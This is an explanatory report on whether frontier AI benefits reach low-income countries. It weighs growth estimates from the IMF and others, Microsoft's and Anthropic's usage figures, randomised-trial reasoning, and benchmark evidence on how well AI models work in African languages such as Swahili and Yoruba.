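# Do the benefits of frontier AI reach low-income countries? The evidence

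## What is claimed, and what would show that a benefit has arrived

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train these models, and people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude or through products that other organisations build with them. One model can answer a medical question, translate a leaflet, mark an essay or write software. Many companies, foundations and international bodies expect these abilities to help poor countries in particular, because doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce there and software can reach places that specialists do not.

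Most public statements on the subject describe what AI could do under good conditions. Showing that it has already made people in poor countries better off requires a measured change in their health, learning or income, and good reason to attribute that change to AI.

### The claims

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is probably the best-known statement of AI's potential benefits from inside a leading laboratory. Amodei argued that "powerful AI", meaning systems well beyond what existed then, could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. Anthropic's Claude models were far weaker when the essay appeared than they are now.

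Amodei began the part about poverty with a doubt: "will everyone have access to these technologies?" Amodei pointed out that developing a cure does not by itself rid the world of a disease, and that many existing health measures have still not reached everyone. GDP per person was about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, against about $75,000 in the United States. Amodei described growth of 20% a year as "a dream scenario" and "perhaps a goal to aim for", and presented the essay's numbers as guesses. An economy growing at that rate would be about six times its original size after a decade. Even at that pace, GDP per person would take about twenty years to rise from $2,000 to $75,000. Amodei expected that faster growth in poor countries would need deliberate effort.

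The Gates Foundation, one of the largest private funders of global health, makes a more modest claim. Its *AI for Equity* says AI "can accelerate progress" toward a world where everyone has the chance of a healthy, productive life, but that this impact "isn't inevitable" and depends on whose needs come first. Mark Suzman, the chief executive, promises only that the foundation will do all it can so that the benefits "reach people who are too often left behind". The foundation concentrates on health, education and agriculture, and has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic. It intends to work with governments, health workers, teachers and farmers across low- and middle-income countries, and with underserved communities in the United States, so a success in Brazil or Ohio would count towards its goal as much as one in Malawi.

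In an article on the news site allAfrica in July 2026, *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Martin Schindler, Nikola Spatafora and Andrew Tiffin estimated that, at current levels of preparedness, AI will add 0.2% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over the next decade, which they called "little more than a rounding error". The gain could reach about 4% over the decade, or nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year, with reliable electricity, affordable broadband, data infrastructure, workers with digital skills, and clear rules on matters such as privacy and competition.

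The longer study behind the article is Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), *Unlocking the Potential*, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow. For each sector of the economy the IMF team multiplies three quantities: exposure (the share of tasks that AI can affect), adoption (the share of workers or firms that use it) and saving (how much cheaper AI makes an affected task). The team then weights each sector by its output relative to GDP and adds the sectors up:

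productivity gain = sum over sectors of (weight × exposure × adoption × saving)

Productivity here means how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. When it rises, firms also invest more, so GDP rises further than productivity does:

GDP gain ≈ productivity gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

Under current conditions, the team estimates a productivity gain of 0.2% and a GDP gain of 0.4% over ten years. The economists' article mistakenly gives 0.2% as the GDP gain, but this matters little because both gains are close to zero. At the top of the range, productivity rises by 2.1% and GDP by about 4%.

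An invented example shows how the estimate can grow tenfold without AI getting better at any single task. The example treats the economy as a single sector with a weight of 1. If AI affects 20% of tasks, 10% of workers use it, and it cuts the cost of each affected task by 10%, the gain is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. If AI instead affects 50% of tasks and 40% of workers use it, with the same cost saving per task, the gain is 2%.

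The IMF's inputs for current conditions are low. About four-fifths of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have little exposure to AI, because so many people farm or do other manual work, compared with about 45% in Europe and the Americas. Adoption is below 10%, according to Microsoft's counts of AI use on Windows computers. The IMF also assumes that savings in agriculture are about a third as large as in manufacturing, construction or services.

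That last assumption is easy to dispute, and Schindler and colleagues themselves cite evidence against it. They write that AI advisory tools for farmers, some of which run on text messages, "have already demonstrated double-digit yield and income gains", with similar early successes emerging in schools and clinics. If so, the current-conditions figure is too pessimistic about the sector in which most of the region's poor people work. The exposure measure also reflects what AI could do when the measure was built, between 2021 and 2023, and the calculation leaves out anything AI might add through new inventions. The team calls the low estimate a diagnosis of present conditions and warns against reading it as a forecast.

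On the other hand, 0.2% may be too high for the poorest countries. The regional figure weights countries by GDP, so South Africa and Nigeria affect it far more than Malawi does. The five countries with the largest estimated gains are South Africa, Mauritius, Nigeria, Botswana and Namibia, none of which is low-income. In several economies with few jobs exposed to AI, the estimated gain is negligible.

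A report commissioned by the African Development Bank puts the gain from AI at $1 trillion by 2035, nearly a third of Africa's current annual output, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). That is several times the IMF's upper figure, though it covers the whole continent and the IMF's covers only sub-Saharan Africa. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the world economy and finds that growth gains in advanced economies could be more than double those in low-income countries. It estimates that better preparedness would narrow the gap but probably not close it. If that is right, AI could make every country richer and still leave poor countries further behind.

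Optimists can point to mobile phones as a precedent. Much of sub-Saharan Africa skipped landlines and went straight to mobile networks, and the continent now holds about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered mobile-money accounts. Schindler and colleagues also cite research by Hjort and Poulsen on the undersea cables that brought faster internet to Africa, which found that employment rose by 4% to 10% in connected areas. Both cases show that the region can adopt a technology quickly when it is affordable. They are weaker evidence that chatbots will spread the same way, because a phone call needs no literacy and works in any language.

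### Which countries are low-income

The World Bank, the international lender to developing countries, sorts economies into four income groups every 1 July, and a country's group helps decide whether it can borrow on easy terms. The groups are based on gross national income per person in the previous year, which is what a country's residents earn at home and abroad, divided by the population and converted to US dollars in a way that smooths out swings in exchange rates. The thresholds below come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), and the country classifications, except South Africa's, come from the July 2026 list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026). The World Bank classed South Africa as upper-middle-income a year earlier, and it is not among the countries that have since changed groups.

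| Income group | Income per person in 2025 | Countries that supply evidence on AI and development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $1,175 or less | Ethiopia, Malawi, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Egypt, Ghana, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tanzania |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | South Africa |

Only 25 countries are now low-income, and 21 of them are in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank counts 48 countries in that region, so most of the region is not low-income, and "Africa" is a poor substitute for "low-income countries". The "Global South" grouping in Microsoft's usage reports is even broader and includes many middle-income countries.

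A country's income group depends partly on how its population is estimated. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) reports that the share of economies in the low-income group fell from 30% in 1987 to 11%. Togo was the only country to leave the group in 2026. Its economy grew by 5.9% in 2025, but the deciding factor was a new census that cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raised measured income per person without making any household richer.

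Much of the best research on AI and development comes from Kenya, Nigeria and India, which are all lower-middle-income countries. How far its findings apply to Malawi or Niger is a matter of judgement. A smallholder in western Kenya may live much like one in Uganda, a similarity that national averages hide. But Kenya has more working clinics, a larger technology industry and more trained staff, and a project may depend on all three without this being obvious. Income is also an imperfect guide to readiness for AI. Schindler and colleagues place low-income Rwanda alongside Kenya and South Africa among the countries with comparatively advanced technology sectors. A result from Kenya is best treated as evidence that something can work in a poor setting, with a separate test needed before assuming the same in a poorer one.

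### The steps between a model and a benefit

Between a company training a model and a person living better, several things have to go right:

1. The company, or someone who builds on its model, offers the system in the country.
2. People can afford it and reach it, which takes a device, electricity, a signal and money for data.
3. It works in a language they speak or read.
4. They use it, for something that matters to them.
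5. The use changes a decision, such as when to plant or whether to take a child to a clinic.
6. The changed decision improves somebody's health, learning or income.

Losses at each step multiply, so few people may benefit even if no single step looks disastrous. Suppose a company already offers a health chatbot in a hypothetical country, which completes step 1, and half of the people who arrive at each of the other five steps get past it. Of 1,000 people, 500 can reach the chatbot, 250 find that it works in their language, 125 use it, about 62 change a decision and about 31 end up healthier, or 3% of the original group.

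Fixing only one step, such as making the chatbot perfect in every local language, would raise the number of people who benefit from 31 to 62, but 94 in every 100 would still be left out. Similarly, in the IMF formula, a large saving on each task has little effect if few workers adopt AI.

The example treats each step as independent of the others, but in practice the same people tend to pass several steps. A person with a smartphone and a data bundle is also more likely to read English, live in a town and have a clinic nearby. If the same 500 people passed every step, half the population would benefit rather than 3%, and nearly all of them would come from the better-off half. The average benefit can therefore look good while the people the Gates Foundation has in mind get nothing.

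Steps 5 and 6 can also result in harm. A wrong answer stated confidently can change a decision, and a farmer who plants on bad advice can end up worse off than one who never asked.

The benefits described so far come from direct use, where the person who benefits also uses the AI. Benefits can also be indirect. A nurse with an AI assistant may catch an error in a prescription for a patient who has never owned a phone, and a weather service may use AI to improve a forecast that it sends out by ordinary text message. South Africa's revenue authority uses data analytics to choose which taxpayers to audit, according to allAfrica, and any extra revenue could in principle pay for public services. In the longer term, AI may help scientists find a drug or a better seed. Much of the hope in Amodei's essay rests on such discoveries, because people can benefit from a malaria vaccine without knowing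 anything about the laboratory that made it.

When the benefit is indirect, the patient or farmer can skip the early steps, but an institution must complete them instead: the clinic needs power and connectivity, the staff must trust the tool, and the pharmacy must have the medicine the tool suggests. Usage figures are also a poor measure of benefit, because counts of chatbot users, such as those Microsoft and Anthropic publish, leave out patients who benefit through a nurse's use of the tool and include users who gained nothing.

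### How to tell whether AI made the difference

Suppose a ministry gives pupils an AI tutor and their test scores rise over the year. The scores would probably have risen anyway, because the pupils are a year older and their teachers kept teaching. To tell whether the tutor helped, one needs to know how much the scores would have risen without it, and nobody can observe that for the same pupils.

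A randomised trial avoids this problem by using a lottery. Researchers might take 100 schools, draw 50 by lot to receive the tutor, and let the other 50, the control group, carry on as before. Because the draw is random, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways no one measured. If the tutored schools end up ahead by more than luck would explain, the tutor is the likely cause. Comparing schools that chose the tutor with schools that did not gives much weaker evidence, because keen, well-run schools volunteer first.

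What a trial can show depends on what the control group gets. If pupils with the AI tutor also spend two extra hours a week in a computer room with a teacher, while the control pupils go home, the trial measures the combined effect of the hours, the teacher and the software. Isolating the effect of the AI would take a third group with the same hours and the same teacher but no chatbot, which makes the trial more expensive.

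The result also depends on which pupils the researchers count. Averaging over every pupil in the schools that won the lottery, including those who never logged on, measures the effect of offering the tutor. That is usually what a government wants to know, since it can offer the tutor but cannot make pupils use it. Comparing only the heavy users with the control group brings back the problem of keenness, because keen pupils might have done better even without the tutor.

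Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. If pupils average 50 points on a test and the standard deviation is 10, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 2 points, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 58th from the bottom. The unit lets people compare programmes that used different tests, but the same 2 points make a larger effect in standard deviations where pupils' scores are closer together.

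The confidence interval around a trial's estimate is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. An estimated effect of 0.2 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.35 is good evidence of some gain, though possibly a small one. The same estimate with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5 is compatible with a large gain, no gain, or slight harm. People often mistakenly report such a result as "no effect", when the trial was too small or too noisy to tell.

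The last distinction is between process measures and outcome measures. Process measures (step 5 in the list above) record what somebody did, such as whether a nurse wrote a fuller note or ordered the right test. Outcome measures (step 6) record what changed for the person, such as whether the patient recovered. Researchers like process measures because small trials can detect changes in them quickly, whereas detecting changes in deaths or harvests takes many participants and a long wait. A better process is encouraging where other research has already tied it to the outcome. Without that evidence it can mislead, because a nurse may write a perfect note about a patient who then cannot afford the treatment.

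Trials follow a few thousand people for a season or a school year, so they miss the economy-wide changes that the IMF team tries to estimate. But the team calculated its 4% figure from assumed inputs, and we can check those inputs only by measuring what happens on real farms and in real clinics and schools.

Even a well-measured gain does not show whose interests a system mainly serves. That also depends on choices such as which languages to test, what to charge and which customers to design for. Effective alignment refers to whose interests a system serves in practice, given how people trained, tested, priced and deployed it, whatever its maker intends.

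## Who uses AI: what Microsoft's and Anthropic's counts show

Microsoft and Anthropic both publish figures on AI use by country. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, from any company, in a given period. Anthropic compares how much each country uses Claude with the size of its population. Microsoft's latest full table lists 23 of the 25 low-income countries, but only three have their own estimates. The other 20 are assigned a regional average.

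### From Windows computers to a national share

Microsoft cannot see who opens ChatGPT on a phone in Lilongwe. It can see which AI services people visit on Windows computers, unless they opt out of sending it usage data (telemetry). Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the technical paper behind the figures, build a national estimate from that data:

AI user share ≈ (share of Windows users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (mobile scaling factor)

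The calculation has six steps.

1. The team counts the Windows users who visited any of 19 AI services, among them ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. One visit is enough to qualify, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). People with less than 90 minutes of total activity in the month drop out of the calculation.
2. Where fewer people than average share their data, the team mixes the country's own figure with the global one. If people share at half the average rate, the result is half national figure and half global average.
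3. The team divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows's share of the computer market, which gives the total number of computers, and then divides by the working-age population. It rescales the answer so that the country with the fewest computers per person scores 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1.
4. To bring in phones, the team multiplies the computer-based share by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in the country. If that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, it uses the regional average instead.
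5. Some people use AI on both devices. The team estimates this overlap by multiplying the computer share by the phone share, and subtracts it.
6. Multiplying the final share by the working-age population gives the number of users.

Microsoft's public reports list internet penetration among the adjustments, but in the formula, internet access affects the result only through the number of computers and the traffic ratio.

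The third step can change the result a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 4 computers for every 100 working-age people, the worst-equipped country has 2, and a country at the 90th percentile has 80. The rescaling turns 4% into 0.1 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or about 12%. If 30% of Windows users visit an AI service, the computer-based share is about 3.7%. If phones carry twice as much web traffic as computers, the phone-based share is 7.4%. Adding the two and subtracting the overlap gives 10.8%, which is in the range Microsoft publishes for much of Africa. Using the true figure of 4% instead of 12% would give 3.6%.

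Misra and colleagues added the floor of 0.1 because estimates for countries with few computers would otherwise come out unrealistically low. They may well be right, but as a result, a large part of the estimate for the poorest countries can come from a number the team chose.

The other weak point is the phone step, which assumes that people on phones are about as likely to use AI as people on computers. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are difficult to validate. In the invented country, phones account for two-thirds of the total. Where few people own a laptop, those who do are more likely to have an office job or a university place, so their AI use probably overstates everyone else's. But using a chatbot inside WhatsApp on a phone leaves no trace on a Windows computer, which pushes the estimate too low. Without a survey, nobody can tell which error is larger.

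### The gap between North and South

Microsoft classes rich industrial economies as the Global North and all other countries as the Global South. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) covers both halves of 2025, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) adds the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft released the second-quarter figures in September, and the Thai news service RYT9 (2026) reported them.

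| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North ÷ South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, writing that adoption in early 2026 was growing "more than twice as fast" in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. Over the whole series, the North's share grew by 26% and the South's by 24%.

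The gap in AI use between the North and the South has widened in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. For every 100 people of working age, the North now has 12.6 more AI users than the South, up from 9.8. A person in the North is about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as a person in the South, nearly the same as a year earlier. When two groups grow at the same percentage rate, the gap in points between them widens. If the South kept growing at its recent pace, it would take nearly three years to reach the share the North has today.

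The world figure for the second quarter, 18.8%, is the population-weighted average of 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, so the North must hold only about a fifth of the world's working-age population. This means that even though the divide is widening, roughly two-thirds of all AI users live in the Global South, as do about two-thirds of the users added since early 2025.

The Global South figures don't isolate low-income countries, because they include middle-income countries such as India, where 17.6% of working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, and South Africa, where 23.1% did.

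### What the figures hold for low-income countries

These are Microsoft's published estimates for the 25 countries in the World Bank's low-income group. The technical paper marks which countries have too little data for their own estimate.

| Low-income countries | AI user share, first quarter of 2026 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambia | 11.4% | Own estimate |
| Syria | 7.5% | Own estimate |
| Rwanda | 7.2% | Own estimate |
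| Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique | 10.9% | Average shared with Angola |
| Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Niger, Sierra Leone | 10.1% | Average shared with six others, including Nigeria and Ghana |
| Central African Republic, Chad, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 8.7% | Average shared with Cameroon and the Republic of the Congo |
| Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Uganda | 7.6% | Average shared with Tanzania |
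| Afghanistan | 6.1% | Average shared with Tajikistan and Turkmenistan |
| North Korea, Yemen | None | No row |

When a country has fewer than 2 million people or too little Windows traffic, Microsoft's researchers pool its data with its neighbours', so the countries with the most Windows traffic count most. The 10.1% for Niger therefore probably reflects mainly people in Nigeria and Ghana, which are both richer. It gives a rough idea of the region but almost no information about Niger.

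A pooled figure in a national row is easy to mistake for a national measurement. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, an earlier publication in the series, names Malawi as a place where adoption is lower because few AI systems serve its languages well. That may be true, but Malawi shares its figure with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so the figure can't show it. The technical paper also divides each country's AI share by the share of its people who are online, which gives 66% for Uganda. That would make Ugandans on the internet more than twice as likely to use AI as Americans on the internet (28%). More likely, the result is meaningless because it divides a regional average by one country's internet figure.

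Gambia, Rwanda and Syria, the three low-income countries with their own estimates, are all far below the world average, which was 17.8% that quarter. People in the Global North were 2.4 times as likely to use AI as people in Gambia and 3.8 times as likely as people in Rwanda, so the North–South ratio of about 1.8 understates the gap with the poorest countries. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by a fifth in Rwanda, as fast as in the North, by 12% in Syria and by 8% in Gambia. The increases in Syria and Rwanda were only about one percentage point each, and changes that small could easily be noise.

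Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those that have their own estimates. On average, 23% of people online in these countries used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia, a lower-middle-income country, the figure was 34%. They conclude that the main obstacle in such countries is internet access, and that people there already want to use AI.

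In early 2026, about 31% of people online in the North used AI, compared with about 23% in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access and nothing else changed, the overall share of people using AI there would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing around half of the gap with the North. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who get online first in a poor country tend to be better educated and better off than those who follow. Misra and colleagues warn that newly connected people may take up AI more slowly.

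### Anthropic's index, and why it looks worse

Anthropic has direct records of Claude use, so it does not need to extrapolate from Windows computers. Its Economic Index report of September 2025 introduced a measure called the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. A country with 2% of the world's working-age people and 0.4% of Claude use would score 0.2. Nigeria scored 0.2 and India scored 0.27. Both are lower-middle-income countries.

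Microsoft's figures are quite different when expressed as the same kind of ratio. Dividing the share of a country's working-age people who use AI by the world's share gives 0.57 for Nigeria (again a regional average) and 0.96 for India in the second half of 2025. Working-age Indians were thus about as likely to use AI as the world average by Microsoft's count, although India used barely a quarter of its proportional share of Claude by Anthropic's.

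Both findings can be true, since they measure different things. Microsoft counts people, so somebody who tried a chatbot once counts as much as a programmer who uses one all day. Anthropic counts the amount of use, so heavy users count for more. Its index also covers only its own product, Claude, and people in poorer countries may prefer others. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that is free and needs no credit card, is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. It notes that firms including Huawei have promoted DeepSeek there. If an African student switches from Claude to DeepSeek, the Anthropic index falls even though the student uses AI as much as before.

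The September report also found that 1% more income per person goes with about 0.7% more Claude use per person. As a formula, use per person is proportional to income per person raised to the power 0.7. For a country ten times poorer than another, that gives

10^(−0.7) ≈ 0.2

or about a fifth of the use. A country half as rich would have about 62% of the use. So use falls with income, though more slowly than income does.

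The two measures differ widely for the poorest countries. The technical paper puts GDP per person at $82,769 in the United States and $1,010 in Rwanda, a ratio of 82. On Anthropic's pattern, a Rwandan would use Claude about one twenty-second as much as an American, but Microsoft's user share for Rwanda is nearly a quarter of the American share. If both are roughly right, a fair number of Rwandans have tried AI and very few use it intensively. That matters for claims about development, because a tool that people use only occasionally is unlikely to transform their work.

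The 0.7 comes from comparing countries at one moment, so it does not mean that a country whose income grew by 10% would see its Claude use grow by 7%. Richer countries also have more reliable electricity, more graduates, more office jobs and more people who read English, and any of these could explain their higher use.

### Does income really explain it?

The economist Ilan Strauss argues that there is little relation between income and AI use among middle-income countries, and points to the Seychelles as an outlier. If so, the fitted line mostly reflects the difference between rich and poor countries, and is a poor guide to use in any particular middle-income country.

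Microsoft's data allow a rough check. The technical paper lists 62 countries that have their own estimates and a GDP per person between about $1,200 and $14,400, which is close to the middle-income range. In the poorer half of this group an average of 10.7% of working-age people used AI in mid-2025, and in the richer half 14.7%. The correlation between income and user share, both on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.5, which means that income accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. One per cent more income goes with about 0.3% more users. (Across all the countries it covers, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.83, which is a slightly different statistic but a much tighter fit.)

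So "little relation" is too strong, but Strauss has a point. Jordan and Sri Lanka had similar incomes, $4,456 and $3,828 per person, yet 25% of working-age people in Jordan used AI, against 6% in Sri Lanka. In Vietnam, where income was $4,282, 21% did. Microsoft's method also produces some of the remaining correlation. It multiplies by the number of computers per person, which is higher in richer countries, so its user share would tend to rise with income even if people at every income level liked AI equally. Anthropic's index has no such term, so it is the better test of the income effect, at least for Claude.

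The Seychelles is weaker evidence. It has around 100,000 people, so a few hundred heavy users could change its score a lot, yet a chart of countries gives it as much space as India. Misra and colleagues saw the same problem in a World Bank ranking based on ChatGPT traffic, which put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis near the top. They give no separate estimate for countries with fewer than 2 million people, so they leave out the Seychelles.

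If income explains only part of the difference among middle-income countries, then schooling, policy or language support may explain some of the rest, and a government can change those faster than it can change national income. It is hard to judge from three usable estimates how far this applies to low-income countries. Gambia is poorer than Rwanda but has a higher share, which is a reason to doubt that income alone determines AI use in low-income countries either.

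### Growth, and what people do with it

OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT are the most encouraging. In September 2025 the company published *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, and reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

That seems to contradict Microsoft's series, in which North and South grow at about the same rate. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If use rises from 1% to 4% of people in one country and from 20% to 30% in another, it has grown by 300% in the first and 50% in the second, but the gap between them has widened from 19 points to 26. Fast growth from a very low base is to be expected early in the spread of any technology. But OpenAI also counts its own users directly, including those on phones, whom Microsoft can only infer from computer data. If phone users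 in poor countries are joining fastest, Microsoft's estimates would be slow to reflect that growth. The periods differ as well, since most of Microsoft's series comes after May 2025.

Anthropic has not found that countries with low use are catching up. Its March 2026 report described Claude use as slightly more concentrated in the leading countries than before. The difference from OpenAI, like the difference in the level of use, may arise because ChatGPT is a mass-market chatbot, while programmers make up a large part of Claude's users.

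What people use AI for also varies with their country's income. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that people in poorer countries were more likely to use Claude for coursework, while people in richer countries were more likely to use it for work and personal matters. In India, according to the September report, more than half of Claude use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. So the typical Claude user in a poorer country seems to be a student or a software developer. Both may gain a good deal, but most of the hopes for AI and development are about smallholder farmers and patients.

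Even among students, the number of users doesn't show how many gained, because a student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof is counted the same as one who copies an essay from it. But the counts do set an upper limit on how many people benefited directly. If Microsoft's estimate for Rwanda is right, about 7 in every 100 working-age Rwandans used an AI service in early 2026, so at most about 7 in 100 can have gained from using one themselves.

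## How well AI works in African languages

Access to a chatbot helps people little if it works badly in their language. Swahili, spoken mainly in Kenya and Tanzania, and Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, are among the African languages researchers test most often. All three countries are lower-middle-income. Test results are scarcer for the languages of low-income countries, such as Chichewa in Malawi, Kinyarwanda in Rwanda and Krio in Sierra Leone. These are low-resource languages, meaning they have little digital text or speech for training and testing AI.

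On multiple-choice exams, the best models now do almost as well in Swahili as in European languages. They are still clearly weaker in Yoruba, and there is little evidence for Chichewa and Krio.

### The gap with English, then and now

OpenAI had ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, translated into five African languages. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares OpenAI's models on the translated questions.

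| Model | English | Swahili | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 80.3% | 62.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 94.8% | 86.5% | 65.8% |

The gap with English shrank from 18 points to 8 in Swahili and from 53 to 29 in Yoruba. Most of the questions offer four answers, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well in Yoruba as it would have by guessing. In Amharic, the working language of the federal government in Ethiopia, a low-income country, the same model scored 6.1%. That is well below chance, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

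The usual test today is MMMLU, a set of about 15,900 exam questions in 57 subjects. According to LLM Stats' *MMMLU*, professional translators put the questions into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A* gives scores for the company's own system: 93.0% in Portuguese, 89.8% in Swahili and 83.9% in Yoruba. MMMLU has no English version, so Portuguese is the strong language used for comparison here. The system gets more than twice as many questions wrong in Yoruba as in Portuguese. These scores come from the vendor itself, and its system isn't a frontier model.

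For those, most published scores are averages. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.67% across the 14 languages, according to *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the model's documentation. A model with that average could have scored 94% in 13 of the languages and only 75% in the last. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compares models and prices, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 94% on Global MMLU, which averages 42 languages, so one weak language would affect the score even less. Anthropic notes that "output quality varies by language".

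Newer models are not always better. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* used OpenAI's figures to compare GPT-5, released in 2025, with the older o3. GPT-5's reasoning version was slightly better in Swahili and Yoruba, but its standard version was slightly worse in all 13 languages tested.

AfroBench-Lite covers 14 African languages and seven kinds of task. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, used it in a report of October 2026. The languages include Kinyarwanda, Amharic, Oromo, Luganda and Lingala, all widely spoken in low-income countries, but not Chichewa or Krio. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, give these results for GPT-4.1, the best of the models they list:

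| Task | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| Exam knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 |
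| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The gap is small when the model only has to classify a sentence, and large when it has to reason or write. Tutoring a child or advising a nurse takes reasoning and writing, so the average probably overstates how well the model performs in the uses that matter most to development. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a 2026 model would probably score higher.

### What a translated exam misses

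MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, an exam written in American English that includes questions about American law and history. The Swahili version therefore partly tests whether a model knows these subjects in Swahili. It is a poor guide to whether the model knows Tanzanian land law or the names farmers use for a maize disease. For part of the original exam, Global MMLU labels the questions that need cultural, geographical or dialect-specific knowledge, so that others can score them separately.

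Professional translators also write cleaner text than most people type. In Yoruba, tone marks change a word's meaning: *ọkọ* is a husband, *ọkọ́* a hoe and *ọkọ̀* a vehicle. Many people leave the marks out when typing on a phone, so the model has to work out the word from context. People also mix languages within a sentence. In addition, multiple-choice questions don't require the model to write in the language.

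One alternative is to write the test in the language from the start. Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB* describes 2,569 expert-reviewed multiple-choice questions from the Swahili curriculum in primary and secondary schools. Its makers warn that a model that is fluent in Swahili may still struggle with the words and arguments in a secondary-school exam. So far they have tested only eight small, openly available models, so the results don't show how frontier models would do.

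### Why quality falls

The most obvious reason is a shortage of text. A language model learns mostly from web pages, and English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). In FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text in languages other than English, Azime and colleagues counted 605 million documents in Russian and less than 0.5% of the total, or fewer than about 23 million, in all African languages together. Much of the African share doesn't come from low-income countries. Among African languages, Moroccan Arabic ranks first in FineWeb2 and Egyptian Arabic ranks first on Wikipedia. Afrikaans is second on both, and Swahili is third or fourth.

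The second reason is how models split text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The software that does the splitting has a fixed vocabulary built from the character strings that were most common in its training text. A common English word usually gets its own token, while a word from a language that is rare in that text breaks into several. The Swahili *hawatakuambia* means "they will not tell you", and each part carries some of that meaning (*ha-* for "not", *wa-* for "they", *-ta-* for the future, *-ku-* for "you"). If the software cuts the word in other places, the model has to recover the meaning from pieces that don't match its grammatical parts.

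Developers also pay by the token, so the same passage can cost more in an African language:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

AnotherWrapper listed Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens on 1 September 2026. Suppose a health chatbot receives 500 tokens of English and writes a 300-token reply. The exchange costs $0.005 + $0.015, or 2 cents. If the same text takes twice as many tokens in Chichewa, it costs 4 cents, and a service handling 100,000 exchanges a month pays $4,000 instead of $2,000. The doubling is an assumption. The real ratio depends on the language and the model's vocabulary, and the developer can lower it by building that vocabulary from more African text.

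A cheaper model would cut both bills, but the Chichewa one would still be twice as large as the English one. People on a free plan or a flat subscription don't pay this bill, but an organisation that builds a service for them does. The organisation could save tokens by translating its input into English and the answer back. However, translation was the AfroBench-Lite task on which GPT-4.1 lagged furthest behind its English performance, and any translation mistake would carry through to the advice.

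A shortage of tests slows improvement too, because developers tend to work on what they can measure. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a benchmark for Latvian and for Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast, attributes the continued focus on a few widely spoken languages to the lack of robust multilingual tests. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), published in September, describes only a plan for testing translation in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, which are spoken in Namibia and Angola, neither of them a low-income country.

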